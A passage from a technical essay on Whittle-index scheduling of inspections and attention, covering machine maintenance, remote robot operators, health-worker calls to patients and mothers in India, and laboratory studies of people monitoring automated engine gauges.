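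Much of the 3.95% shortfall came from the meter readings. An index policy that could see every device's state came within 1.7% of the optimum, so ranking by index accounts for less than half of the shortfall. The test was also fairly easy, because with 100 devices and a 5% chance of failure, at most five fail between signals on average, and five crews can almost keep up. A pool in which most failures had to wait would have been a harder test of the ranking.

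*Restless bandits with controlled restarts* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2019) simulates five machines, few enough to compare the index policy with the exact optimum. Each machine wears out through five visible stages, and a repair returns it to new. The index policy came within 0.35% of the optimal cost with one repair per period, and within 0.03% with two. It also did significantly better than a myopic policy.

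Lopes Gerum, Altay and Baykal-Gürsoy (2019), in *Data-driven predictive maintenance scheduling policies for railways*, applied the method to railway track. They predict defects in the rails and track geometry from easily obtained data, and deliberately guard against predicting too few. A Markov decision process uses the predictions to schedule inspections and maintenance. When crews are scarce, Whittle indexes determine which work comes first, and the schedule changes as new data alter the predictions. They report accurate predictions and effective long-term schedules.

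### When a device has an index

Akbarzadeh and Mahajan proved that a device is always indexable if a visit resets it, for any failure pattern and any costs. A visit returns the device to the same starting point regardless of its condition, so what happens afterwards is equally good or bad in every case, and a higher price makes it worse by the same amount. No state can therefore become more worth checking as the price rises. The result covers machines with hidden states as well as visible ones.

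Without a reset, it is harder to show that a problem is indexable. Whittle had no simple conditions that guarantee indexability, and *Bandit Processes and Index Policies* (Weber, 2013) still called the matter "somewhat mysterious". According to Niño-Mora, most proofs first show that a threshold policy is best at every price, then find the threshold for each price, and finally show that the threshold moves in only one direction as the price rises. Some researchers assume that a threshold policy is best instead of proving it. *Risk-Aware Decision Making in Restless Bandits* (Akbarzadeh, Adulyasak and Delage, 2024) notes that most studies use the index policy even though indexability is not guaranteed.

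The index is usually quick to compute. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits and an O(K^3) algorithm to compute Whittle index* (2020) gives a method that computes it for any indexable device with K states in a number of steps proportional to K³. If the belief is rounded to one of 1,000 values, that is around a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. The department needs to do this only once for each type of device.

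The best policy is harder to work out when checks can be wrong. Meshram, Manjunath and Gopalan (2016), in *On the Whittle Index for Restless Multi-armed Hidden Markov Bandits*, studied systems in which a check gives a noisy yes-or-no signal. In general, they could prove only that the best policy is approximately a threshold, with a possible exception in a small range of beliefs, and that the systems are approximately indexable. Even these results require the decision-maker to discount future rewards heavily enough. Similarly, in the single-machine models, a fallible test could turn a simple policy into one with six bands.

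Researchers are still working on this. *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (2026) analyses indexability when the feedback can be wrong, and notes that an earlier study of imperfect detection left the question open. *From Relaxed Indexability to Exact Indexability* (2026) looks for a way to get from a weaker form of indexability to the full property when the states are only partly observable. A department with reliable tests and technicians who repair the faults they find can use the formula for W(t) without waiting for the results of this research.

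The index also assumes that the department knows the failure rates and cares only about the average loss. Akbarzadeh and colleagues relax both assumptions. They pass each device's total reward through a utility function, which can penalise one very bad outcome more than several mildly bad ones, and give conditions under which an index still exists. This could matter for device B, whose rare failures cost $200 an hour. When the failure rates are unknown, they use Thompson sampling. At the start of each round, the planner draws a set of plausible rates from its current probability distribution, schedules inspections as if those rates were true, and updates the distribution from the results. The total reward lost while learning grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. The bound on the total loss rises with the square of the number of devices,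 so the guarantee is weaker for larger pools.

### How close the index comes to the optimum

No efficient method is likely to solve every restless-bandit problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. This is true even if nothing about the devices is random. Guha, Munagala and Shi (2007) point out in *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* that the proof also rules out good approximations, because even deciding whether the best policy earns any reward is PSPACE-hard. These results concern the worst cases, so the index can still work well on devices as simple as standby generators.

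The strongest reason to trust the index applies to large pools of devices. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, let the number of devices and the number of checks grow in a fixed ratio. They proved that the best reward per device under the hard limit approaches the best reward under the average limit. Chance events largely cancel out in a large pool. If the number of devices with an index high enough to justify a check averages 1,000, the actual number will usually be within a few dozen of that, so a department with capacity for 1,000 checks seldom has to leave many of them unchecked.

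The index policy reaches this level only if the devices are indexable and the share of devices in each state approaches a stable value. Weber and Weiss use differential equations to follow how these shares change in a large pool under the index policy. If the shares always approach the same stable values, the policy is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall per device shrinks to zero as the pool grows. If they keep cycling, too many devices need attention at some times and too few at others, however large the pool. Convergence is usually difficult to check, but Niño-Mora reports that Weber and Weiss proved it for devices with three states.

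With four states, they found a counterexample to Whittle's conjecture that the index policy is always asymptotically optimal. In Weber's figures, 83.5% of the devices receive attention at any time, and the shares of devices in each state never settle. The index policy earns 9.9993 per device where the relaxed problem allows 10, a loss of less than a hundredth of a percent.

Few departments have thousands of devices, and guarantees for small pools are weaker. Guha and colleagues studied systems that switch at random between a good and a bad state, where only a visit reveals the current state. The same problem arises when a drone flies between sites where something interesting may or may not be happening. They proved that a slightly modified Whittle index achieves at least half of the optimum for any number of sites. They also found cases in which every index policy falls short of the optimum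 by a fixed proportion. The guarantee of one half is far looser than the gap of a few percent seen in simulations, but it holds for every combination of parameters.

### Jobs that tie up the inspector

Guha and colleagues also proved that the index can fail badly with two machines and one repair crew. The failures in their example are visible, but the crew can't interrupt a repair. Each machine earns 1 per step while it works. Machine 1 works for ten steps on average and then needs a repair that takes about 10,000 steps. Machine 2 breaks down after every step of work, but its repair takes only one step.

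The crew should ignore machine 1. With the crew's full attention, machine 2 works half the time and earns 0.5 per step, while machine 1 would earn only about 0.001.

The index policy instead repairs machine 2 first, because machine 2 has the higher index when both are broken. One step later, machine 2 is working and needs nothing, while machine 1 is still broken and has a small positive index. The crew therefore starts on machine 1 and stays there for about 10,000 steps. Machine 2 breaks down almost at once and stays broken until the crew is free again. Together the two machines earn about 0.0015 per step, about 300 times less than machine 2 could earn alone. This ratio grows without limit as machine 1's repairs get longer.

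The policy fails because each index is calculated from one machine alone. Machine 1's index correctly gives each step of the crew's time there a value slightly above zero. But the crew is committing 10,000 steps, nearly all of which it could have spent on machine 2. If the crew could interrupt a repair, it would return to machine 2 as soon as that machine failed. An earlier proof by Munagala and Shi shows that, when repairs can be interrupted and machines either work or don't, the index policy earns at least about two-thirds of the optimum.

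Guha and colleagues offer an alternative policy for repairs the crew can't interrupt. It sets a single price for the whole pool and leaves out any machine that isn't worth repairing at that price, even if the crew has nothing else to do. In the example, it would leave machine 1 broken. They proved that this policy always earns at least half the optimum.

The same problem can arise with hidden failures if some checks take much longer than others. A technician might begin a two-day test of a valve because nothing else is due, and then be unavailable when several generators need a check the next morning. When all checks are short and take about the same time, as in the formula for W(t), the technician is free again before the next choice and the problem doesn't arise.

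Travel causes a milder version of it. A technician at device A may do better to check it before driving two hours to device B, even if B has the higher index. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (Tian and Shone, 2026) reviews recent maintenance models that use Whittle indexes, including one from 2020 with imperfect repairs and one from 2025 with limited capacity. None of these models allows for travel time between machines, and Tian and Shone note that bandit models become much harder to solve once switching takes time or costs money.

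In their own model, one repairer moves through a network of machines that wear out in visible stages, and can turn back or change course on the way. They designed an index that accounts for travel and proved that it is optimal in some special cases. For the general case, the repairer's computer simulates what would follow from each possible move and picks the best. If no move is clearly best in the simulations, it uses the index. In their experiments, this method came close to the optimum even when the system changed 100 times a second, which left the computer very little time to simulate.

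## One supervisor for a fleet of robots or a list of patients

The Whittle index, the highest price at which attending to a case now is still worthwhile, can also rank cases that compete for a person's attention. A remote operator can take over only one robot at a time, and a health worker can phone only so many patients in a week. A technician who finds a dead generator repairs it, but a takeover or a phone call may not fix the problem, and it can also help before anything has failed. The value of attending to a case therefore depends on how much the attention helps, which is harder to estimate than a failure rate.

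### Operators for delivery robots

In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021), Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues consider robots that drive themselves through a city along a series of waypoints, with a few remote operators to help them. A robot's state is the waypoint it has reached and whether it is working or stuck. At each step, a working robot may reach the next waypoint, stay where it is or get stuck, for instance in a pothole. A stuck robot stays stuck until an operator takes over. Operators can also drive robots that are working.

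In the simulations, each step before the goal costs 2 for a working robot and 4 for a stuck one, plus 0.75 if an operator is helping. The obvious rule of sending operators only to stuck robots did worst of all the rules tested. Suppose a robot at a busy crossing has a 30% chance per step of getting across by itself and a 40% chance of getting stuck. An operator has an 80% chance per step of getting it across, stuck or not. The average cost of the crossing is 2.75/0.8, or 3.44, if an operator drives the robot from the start, and 6.25 if the operator waits until it gets stuck.

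Dahiya and colleagues proved that a robot always has a valid index if an operator can drive it to the next waypoint equally well whether it is working or stuck. If the operator must first free the robot, which then tries again from the same waypoint, their proof requires that robots do not get stuck too often and that operators free them often enough. In one example, an operator needs at least a 15% chance of success per step. These conditions are stricter than necessary. Depending on the discount factor, 940 to 999 of 1,000 random cases had a valid index, but only 452 to 700 met the conditions.

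For teams of up to four robots and two operators, small enough to compute the exact optimum, the index policy's cost was within about 13% of the optimal cost. In larger teams, of up to 25 robots, the policy did better than the three simpler rules. With nine robots and three operators, it computed an allocation in less than two microseconds, while a rule that looked two steps ahead took about a minute.

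The operators in this model are simulated and always go where the system sends them. None of the failures are hidden, because the system is given all the probabilities in advance and every robot's state at every step. The model can therefore be used to decide which robot to help, but not how often a supervisor should check a robot that seems to be fine. That would require the state to include a belief, as it does for the electricity switches.

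### When people follow a computed schedule

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested a computed allocation of attention on people in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*. Participants had eight minutes to guide simulated robots through a building and collect up to 22 tokens. To pick up a token, they had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a robot's video. Their score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

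In a first study, 16 people managed teams of two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were best with four to six. Someone with eight robots could have left two outside, but only three participants did. Most sent in too many and spent the last minute trying to get them out.

Crandall and colleagues used this study's records to estimate how a robot's situation changes with and without the operator's attention, and how long it takes to switch between robots. They then simulated missions under different priority rules. Each rule ranked four kinds of robot that might need attention, with a separate ranking for each of eight minutes, which gives 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible rules. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. According to the simulation, the best rule they found would raise the average score with eight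 robots by almost three points.

Twelve new participants then managed eight robots with three versions of the controls. When participants chose robots unaided, their choices matched the computed rule about 50% of the time, compared with 30% for random choices. When the screen highlighted the recommended robots, choices matched about 60% of the time. When the computer picked the robot and participants could switch off its selection, choices matched over 95% of the time.

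The scores did not differ significantly between the three versions, though the average was lowest when the computer chose the robot. This was partly because participants spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than when they chose for themselves, as they sometimes had to work out what was happening to it. The simulation had assumed that these times would stay the same. When Crandall and colleagues put in the longer times, the simulation's predictions fitted the results.

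An even smaller change had already made the predictions inaccurate. A computer upgrade since the first study had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers had to correct for this before they could compare the simulation with the results.

Eight of the 12 participants liked the recommendations best, and some said the highlights drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. Eight liked the computer's selections least, although they reported a lower workload with them.

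Unaided participants departed from the computed rule half the time, so an analyst who used it as a normative benchmark would have judged them poor supervisors. But following the rule almost completely did not raise their scores. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest improvement, so the rule may still have helped. But the analyst has to measure how long a takeover takes in people who are following the benchmark, because the time can be different when they choose for themselves.

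This time also depends on how tired or busy the operator is. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) models someone who handles a queue of tasks, such as luggage scans. The person works fastest at a moderate level of mental load and more slowly when bored or overloaded. In the paper's numerical examples, the person should work carefully when the load is near that level and the queue is short, work faster as the queue grows, and rest when overloaded if few tasks are waiting. The model assumes that a computer can read the person's mental load from brain activity or eye movements. Without such readings, a supervisor's check cost c is at best an average over faster and slower hours.

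### Patients whose condition only a visit reveals

In both robot studies, the computer could detect which robots needed help. A health worker who supports tuberculosis patients may not know which patients need help. The patients take their medicine at home, and the worker learns whether one has stopped taking it only by visiting or phoning.

Mate, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions*, call this a collapsing bandit because a visit removes, or "collapses", the uncertainty about a patient's state. Each patient is in a good or a bad state. A visit reveals the state and changes the chance that the patient will be in the good state the next day. Without a visit, the state keeps changing unseen.

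Let λ be the daily chance that a patient who takes the medicine stops, and μ the daily chance that one who has stopped starts again without a visit. If b is the belief that the patient has stopped, the next day's belief is

λ(1 − b) + (1 − μ)b

Let b₁ be the belief one day after a visit. After u days it is

b(u) = B + (b₁ − B)(1 − λ − μ)^(u−1), where B = λ/(λ + μ)

The belief thus drifts toward B, the long-run share of unvisited patients who are not taking the medicine. The belief about a generator returns to zero after every check, but the belief about a patient can restart from either of two values, because a visit does not always work. Suppose that λ and μ are both 10%. The day after a visit, a patient found taking the medicine has a 5% chance of having stopped, and a patient found to have stopped has a 40% chance of still not taking it.

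| Days since the visit | Belief if the patient was taking the medicine | Belief if the patient had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 21% | 44% |
| 7 | 38% | 47% |
| 14 | 48% | 49% |

In this example, a visit raises the chance that the patient takes the medicine the next day from 10% to 60% if the patient has stopped, but only from 90% to 95% otherwise, so the worker should visit the patients most likely to have stopped. If visits could encourage patients who were wavering but hardly ever got anyone who had stopped to start again, the worker should instead visit the patients most likely to be still taking the medicine. A high probability that a patient has stopped is therefore not enough to justify a visit.

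Mate and colleagues derived conditions under which each order is optimal and proved that the patients are indexable if one or the other is optimal at every price. Their simulations suggest that no other pattern is optimal, which would make every collapsing bandit indexable, but they did not prove this.

The value of a visit also depends on how long its benefit lasts. Suppose patients A and B have both stopped taking their medicine. A visit raises A's chance of taking it the next day from 50% to 90%, and B's from 1% to 31%. A myopic worker visits A. But A often resumes unaided after a day or two, so if A has a 90% chance of continuing from one day to the next, the visit gains only about 0.7 days of treatment in total. B rarely resumes without a visit, so if B's chance of continuing is 95%, a visit gains about five days. In simulations with many patients like A, the myopic policy did worse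 than choosing patients at random.

Mate and colleagues also ran simulations based on the records of real tuberculosis patients. For 200 patients over 180 days, their method of computing the index took three seconds. An earlier general method took over an hour and gave almost the same results. The records showed when patients took their medicine but not when health workers had intervened, so the researchers had to assume how much an intervention helps.

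*Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) extends the model to patients with three states and gives conditions under which they are indexable. In its simulations, the index policy beat both the myopic policy and a simple rotation in some cases, and at least matched the myopic policy in the others. It leaves public health applications for future work.

### Phone calls to mothers in India

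The largest field trials of restless bandits concern a different health programme, in which ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of the women stop listening. Health workers can phone some of them to encourage them and sort out problems, but there are far more women than the workers can call.

In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) used a Whittle index to choose whom to call. They counted a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The phone system logs engagement for everyone, whether or not a health worker calls, so the problem is not a collapsing bandit. The hidden quantity is how each woman would respond to a call.

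The trial began in April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. The researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups of about 7,670. In one group, health workers phoned an average of 225 women a week, chosen by the index. In another, they phoned the same number in order of enrolment. They made no such calls to the third group, although any woman could request one.

Engagement usually declines over time, so the researchers added up how far it had fallen below its starting level each week. In the group without calls, the total loss was 1,944 weeks of engagement, summed across all the women. Calls chosen by the index prevented the loss of 622 of those weeks (32%), while calls made in order of enrolment prevented the loss of 101 (5%). Each call gained about 0.4 weeks of listening with the index and about 0.06 in order of enrolment.

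In the first week, all of the calls chosen by the index went to women who were not listening, compared with 64% of the calls made in order of enrolment. By the seventh week, 31% of the non-listeners chosen by the index were listening, compared with 14% of those called in order of enrolment.

The evidence that the index calls beat no calls is fairly good (p = 0.044, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time), but the evidence that the index beat the simple order is weaker (p = 0.098). *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) re-analysed the trial with a less noisy method and estimated that the index calls prevented 815 drops.

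### Estimating what a call does

The researchers needed four probabilities to calculate a woman's index: her chance of listening next week if she listens this week and if she does not, each with and without a call. No woman stays in the programme long enough for the researchers to estimate all four from her record alone, and few women receive more than one or two calls.

Mate and colleagues therefore pooled the records of 4,238 earlier participants. They sorted these women into 40 clusters by how their listening changed when nobody called, and estimated the effect of a call for each cluster as a whole. A statistical model then assigned each new participant to a cluster from details such as her age, education and income. Some clusters still had no usable data on calls, so the researchers filled the gaps with a rule of thumb.

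Even pooled data can leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a cluster's records contain 20 calls to women who had stopped listening, and six of them listened the following week. The estimated success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 54%. If 15% of such women start listening again without a call, the benefit of calling could be anywhere from nothing to 39 percentage points. This kind of error matters more than an error in a generator's failure rate, which the square-root rule dampens. The value of a call is roughly proportional to its effect, so doubling the estimated effect roughly doubles the index.

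If health workers always follow the index, they rarely call women in clusters with low estimates, so they may never correct an estimate that is too low. A few random calls would supply the missing evidence, as a few random checks would for the gear machine.

Later versions of the system used decision-focused learning, which trains the statistical model to produce good choices of whom to call rather than accurate probabilities. The two aims can conflict. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening by 30 percentage points and another's by 20. Estimates of 60 and 40 would lead to the right choice, even though they are much less accurate than estimates of 24 and 26, which would lead to the wrong one.

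*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this method with 9,000 women in three equal groups. In each of two groups, health workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks. Compared with no calls, calls chosen by decision-focused learning reduced the fall in engagement by 31%, while calls chosen by first estimating the probabilities and then calculating the index reduced it by only 10%. In the 2021 trial, which also used probabilities estimated first, the reduction was 32%, even though there were enough calls for only about a fifth of the group instead of three-fifths. The women and the statistical models differed between the trials, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that one trial's result does not reliably predict the next.

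Trials like these are also hard to analyse. Standard statistical tests assume that outcomes are independent, but here they are not, because whether a woman receives a call depends on how everyone else in her group ranks. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) develops valid tests that compare the women who received calls with the women in the control group whom the same index would have selected. Leaving out the many women whom the index would not select in either group usually makes the confidence intervals less than half as wide. The paper also re-analyses the 9,000-woman trial and confirms its main conclusions.

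### From listening to health

The system went into regular use in April 2022, and Verma and colleagues report that it had served more than 350,000 mothers when the project ended in 2025. The trials up to then had measured only listening, which is useful only if it improves health.

*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a trial that drew on 34,453 registered women. Health workers made the calls between February and April 2024, and interviewers later surveyed 701 women who had answered one and 850 from the control group. In the first two of the three cohorts, 31% of the women who had answered a call were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24% of the control group (p = 0.041). The difference for iron tablets was similar in size but less certain (p = 0.098). More of the women who had answered a call could also give their baby's birth weight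 correctly (p = 0.008).

This is modest evidence of better health behaviour. The researchers compared 22 survey scores in these cohorts, and two passed the usual 5% threshold, when about one would pass by chance alone. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to its higher level of listening even without calls. The comparison may also favour the calls, because the women in the calls group had all answered a health worker's call, while the control group included women who might not have answered one.

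The control group received no calls, so the study cannot show whether using the index to choose whom to call worked better than a simpler rule would have. Of these trials, only the 2021 trial made that comparison.

ARMMAN also discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening did not change, so in this trial and in the deployed system each woman could receive only one call. With that limit, the decision is when to call each woman rather than how often. Calling her this week rules out calling her in a later week, when a call might do more good, and an index calculated for repeated calls would not account for this.

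## Operators watching an automated gauge in the laboratory

In studies of robots and patients, researchers had to estimate how often things go wrong and how much attention helps. In a laboratory, experimenters schedule the failures, so they know exactly how often and when failures occur. In the best-known experiments of this kind, people do other work while a computer monitors a set of engine gauges.

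### Three tasks and an imperfect computer

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered with a joystick and managed the aircraft's fuel while a computer monitored the engine gauges and corrected most of the malfunctions they showed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the task from an experiment with 24 people. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges moves away from the middle. If the computer detects this, a red light comes on and the computer corrects the fault in four seconds. If it doesn't, a green "OK" light stays on and the participant has to press a key. If the participant doesn't press it within ten seconds, the pointer returns to the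 middle and the experimenters count a miss. The hidden failure is the computer's failure to correct a malfunction, and the detection window w is ten seconds.

The computer corrected either 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) or nine (56.25%), which left two or seven for the participant to find. For some participants this reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

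In the 1993 study, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, and those whose automation had variable reliability detected 82%. When the gauges were the only task, participants detected about 97% of malfunctions whether reliability was constant or variable, so the failures were evidently visible.

If operators look at evenly spaced times and never miss a failure when they look, a detection rate of 33% corresponds to one look every 30 seconds, and 82% to one every 12 seconds. If they look at random times, the average intervals are 25 and 6 seconds. These intervals are only inferences, because a count of detected failures does not measure how often anyone looked.

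The two conditions also differ less in the number of failures missed than in detection rate. A participant who detects a third of failures misses an average of 1.3 of the two in a high-reliability block. A participant whose automation varies in reliability faces an average of 4.5 failures per block and misses 0.8 of them.

In the 1992 experiment, the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups started out alike and diverged after the first ten minutes. Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that when automation behaves consistently, people form a fixed opinion of it early on and stop questioning it. The constant group did not track or manage fuel any better than the variable group, so giving the gauges less attention did not visibly improve its performance on the other tasks.

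The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, so participants had to find all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group. A person who rarely checks the gauges is also slow to learn that the gauges now need checking more often, since only checking can reveal the change.

The instructions make it hard to say what the right rate of checking was. During training, the experimenters asked participants to give equal attention to all three tasks. They then told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges would be automated. Participants still had to supervise the automation, but those who followed the advice to focus on the other tasks had some reason to neglect the gauges. Both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between the groups.

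*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1997 experiment that moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. People whose automation had constant reliability still monitored the gauges poorly, so the position of the gauges was not the main problem. Prinzel also describes an earlier study in which people monitored only an air-traffic display. An automated aid failed twice in two hours, and participants responded more slowly to the first failure but faster to the second.

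Competing tasks seem to matter more. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues automated the tracking or fuel task instead of the gauges. Participants responded faster to malfunctions on the gauges, though the benefit of automation generally shrank with practice. In inspection-model terms, the manual tasks raise the check cost c, and practice at them lowers it.

### A cost for every pattern of looking

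Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, repeated the experiment with an eye tracker. To judge the eye-tracking results, they calculated how often a participant should have looked, based on the performance that each pattern of looking makes possible (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004, in *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*).

Let x, y and z be the number of looks per second at the gauges, the tracking display and the fuel display. Experienced operators need at least half a second per look, and Bagheri and Jamieson allowed their novices a full second. A participant can look at only one display at a time, so

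x + y + z ≤ 1

Each task has its own cost, which depends only on how often the participant looks at it. The gauge cost G(x) is the share of automation failures that the participant misses. The tracking cost R(y) is the share of time that the aircraft spends outside its target area, and the fuel cost F(z) is the share of time that the fuel is outside its limits. The total cost is

C = G(x) + R(y) + F(z)

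Each task has a penalty of 1 if the participant never looks at its display and 0 if they look at it all the time. The three penalties have equal weight because participants were told that the tasks were equally important, so missing every automation failure is as bad as never having the aircraft in its target area.

Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that each cost follows a falling S-shaped curve, flat at both ends. To estimate each curve's two constants, they ran a pilot study in which people looked at one display in time with a metronome. For the gauges, they averaged over different starting times. For tracking, five people each did a five-minute session at each of three rates, and for fuel, three people each did four ten-minute blocks at each rate. Each curve had to pass through the result for the middle rate and stay within the spread of results at the other two.

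The flat start suits tracking, where a very occasional look barely helps, but it suits the gauges less well. Even one look every five minutes has some chance of finding a failure, and looking twice as often doubles that chance, so the gauge cost should fall in a straight line at first. Further measurements at other rates came close to the fitted gauge curve, so the error may not matter much at the rates Bagheri and Jamieson tested.

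The best pattern of looking minimizes C. Extra looks can only help in this model, so the participant should use all of them, and x + y + z equals 1. At the minimum, moving a small amount of attention from one display to another gains nothing, so the three curves have the same slope. That common slope plays the same role as the price per check for a pool of devices. It measures how much tracking or fuel management worsens for each look given to the gauges.

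| Display | Looks per second, high reliability | Looks per second, low reliability | Seconds between looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 0.232 | 0.228 | about 4.3 |
| Tracking | 0.651 | 0.654 | about 1.5 |
| Fuel | 0.117 | 0.118 | about 8.5 |

The best rates are almost identical for the two levels of reliability. Participants cannot fully achieve them because they also have to look at the keyboard to operate the controls. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore treat these rates as a reference for comparing strategies, not as a target.

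The model's advantages as a normative benchmark are that its costs come from the pilot study, not from the behavior being judged, and that it gives definite numbers. But like Smallwood's model, it accounts only for the time taken from the other displays, not for effort.

Participants could probably also move some looks from the optimal schedule to a different display without doing much worse. Bagheri and Jamieson point out that the limit on looks is loose enough for participants to do almost perfectly on all three tasks at once.

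### What the eye movements revealed

Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to 24 participants, who had each completed twelve ten-minute blocks. Those with constant, highly reliable automation detected fewer failures than any other group and looked at the gauges less often. Their overall pattern of looking was also the worst by the model's measure. In the 1992 experiment, by contrast, people with constant low reliability had done as badly as those with constant high reliability.

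The overall costs of the constant low-reliability group and of one of the two variable groups were also significantly above the minimum. Participants in every group looked too little at the tracking display and too much at the fuel display. On the gauges alone, the constant high-reliability group differed significantly from the optimum, but the variable groups did not.

That group's gauge cost rose over the first three blocks and then began to fall. By the eighth block, the group was monitoring about as efficiently as the others. Researchers had expected complacency to grow as people spent more time with reliable automation, so Bagheri and Jamieson take the improvement as evidence against complacency.

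The improvement is good evidence against growing complacency, but weaker evidence that there was none at the start. By Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, the group could have been complacent in the early blocks and improved later, perhaps because the manual tasks needed less attention after an hour of practice. The trend in total cost across all groups was also uncertain (p = 0.09).

The group's looking improved, but its detection rate stayed significantly below that of the others. At the optimal rate, at least two looks fall inside every ten-second window, so a person who notices a failure whenever they look at one would miss none. People who look this often and still miss failures must be overlooking some while looking at the gauge, or bunching their looks and leaving long gaps. The average rate of looking is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

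Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that motivation also plays a part. A participant who looks every 4.3 seconds makes about 140 looks in a block, which is 70 for each failure when the automation is highly reliable and 20 when it is less reliable. Participants also received no message when they missed a failure. If finding failures is what rewards people for looking, they get little reward when the automation is reliable.

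They therefore suggest that less reliable automation might lead to more efficient monitoring. But less reliable automation also leaves more failures to find. A participant with seven failures per block has to catch five to miss as few as someone with two failures who catches none. If the second person catches a third of their failures, the first has to catch 81% to match them.

The model also assumes that participants look at the fuel display at even intervals. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that a sensible person would look more often when a tank is close to its limit, as in Senders's account of check-reading, and would look again soon after changing a pump setting. A participant who does this may perform better than the model predicts for their average rate of looking.

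### Why the automation's reliability drops out

Under the square-root rule, a generator that fails 3.5 times as often needs 1.9 times as many checks. It therefore seems odd for someone to check automation equally often whether it fails twice or seven times in ten minutes. A short derivation confirms that the automation differs from the generator because of the detection window.

Suppose failures happen at rate λ, a look costs c, and a look always finds a failure that began within the last w seconds. A failure that nobody finds in that time costs a fixed amount L, and there is no further loss. If the participant looks every T seconds and T is at least w, a look catches a share w/T of failures. The cost per second is

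c/T + λL(1 − w/T) = λL + (c − λLw)/T

If c is less than λLw, the last term is negative, so the participant should shorten T to w, but no further, because looking more often adds cost without catching more failures. If c is more than λLw, the last term is positive, so the participant should make T as long as possible, which means never looking.

The failure rate determines whether looking is worthwhile, but does not affect the length of the interval. In the flight simulation, w is ten seconds and a block lasts 600 seconds. A look therefore has a 3.3% chance of finding a failure with the highly reliable automation, which fails twice per block, and an 11.7% chance with the less reliable kind, which fails seven times. Looking is worthwhile only if a look costs less than that percentage of L. If it costs 5% of L, the best policy is to ignore the highly reliable automation and look at the less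 reliable kind every ten seconds.

Bagheri and Jamieson give part of this reason. They explain that failures come at random with no sign on the screen, so catching any given share of them takes the same rate of looking. This explanation corresponds to the w/T in the derivation, but it doesn't show whether catching that share is worth the effort.

In their model this question hardly arises, because the gauge cost is the share of failures that the participant misses. Missing both of two failures adds the same gauge cost as missing all seven. In the derivation, L is then larger when failures are rarer, so λL stays the same and reliability has no effect. If each missed failure instead does the same harm, as it might in a real aircraft, the participant has more reason to watch the less reliable automation.

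When looking is clearly worthwhile, the derivation also gives a sharper benchmark than the generator models do. Suppose a look costs 1% of L and the automation fails seven times per block. Looking every ten seconds costs 0.6L per block, all of it from the looks. Looking every 20 seconds costs 3.8L, more than six times as much, because the participant misses half of the failures. For a generator, doubling the best interval raises the cost by only 25%.

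These results require that a look never overlooks a failure. If each look misses an existing failure with probability β, independently of earlier looks, a second look within the window can catch what the first one missed. The best policy is then to fit a whole number of looks, n, into each window. Going from n to n + 1 looks costs an extra c per window and catches a further share βⁿ(1 − β) of failures, so the extra look is worthwhile if

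c < λLw × βⁿ(1 − β)

The failure rate now affects the interval as well. The table shows the best interval for the flight simulation's window and failure counts.

| Cost of a look (share of L) | Looks never miss, 2 failures per block | Looks never miss, 7 failures per block | Looks miss half, 2 failures per block | Looks miss half, 7 failures per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 s | 10 s | 5 s | 2.5 s |
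| 1% | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 3.3 s |
| 2% | 10 s | 10 s | never | 5 s |
| 5% | never | 10 s | never | 10 s |
| 10% | never | 10 s | never | never |

If each look misses half of failures and carries a penalty of 1% of L, someone with the less reliable automation should look three times as often. The claim that the best rate of looking does not depend on reliability is therefore correct when looks catch every failure and carry a moderate penalty, or when the loss depends only on the share of failures missed, but it is not a general rule for supervising automation. An analyst cannot infer complacency from a low rate of looking at very reliable automation without also knowing the penalty for each look.

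### When every sample has a price

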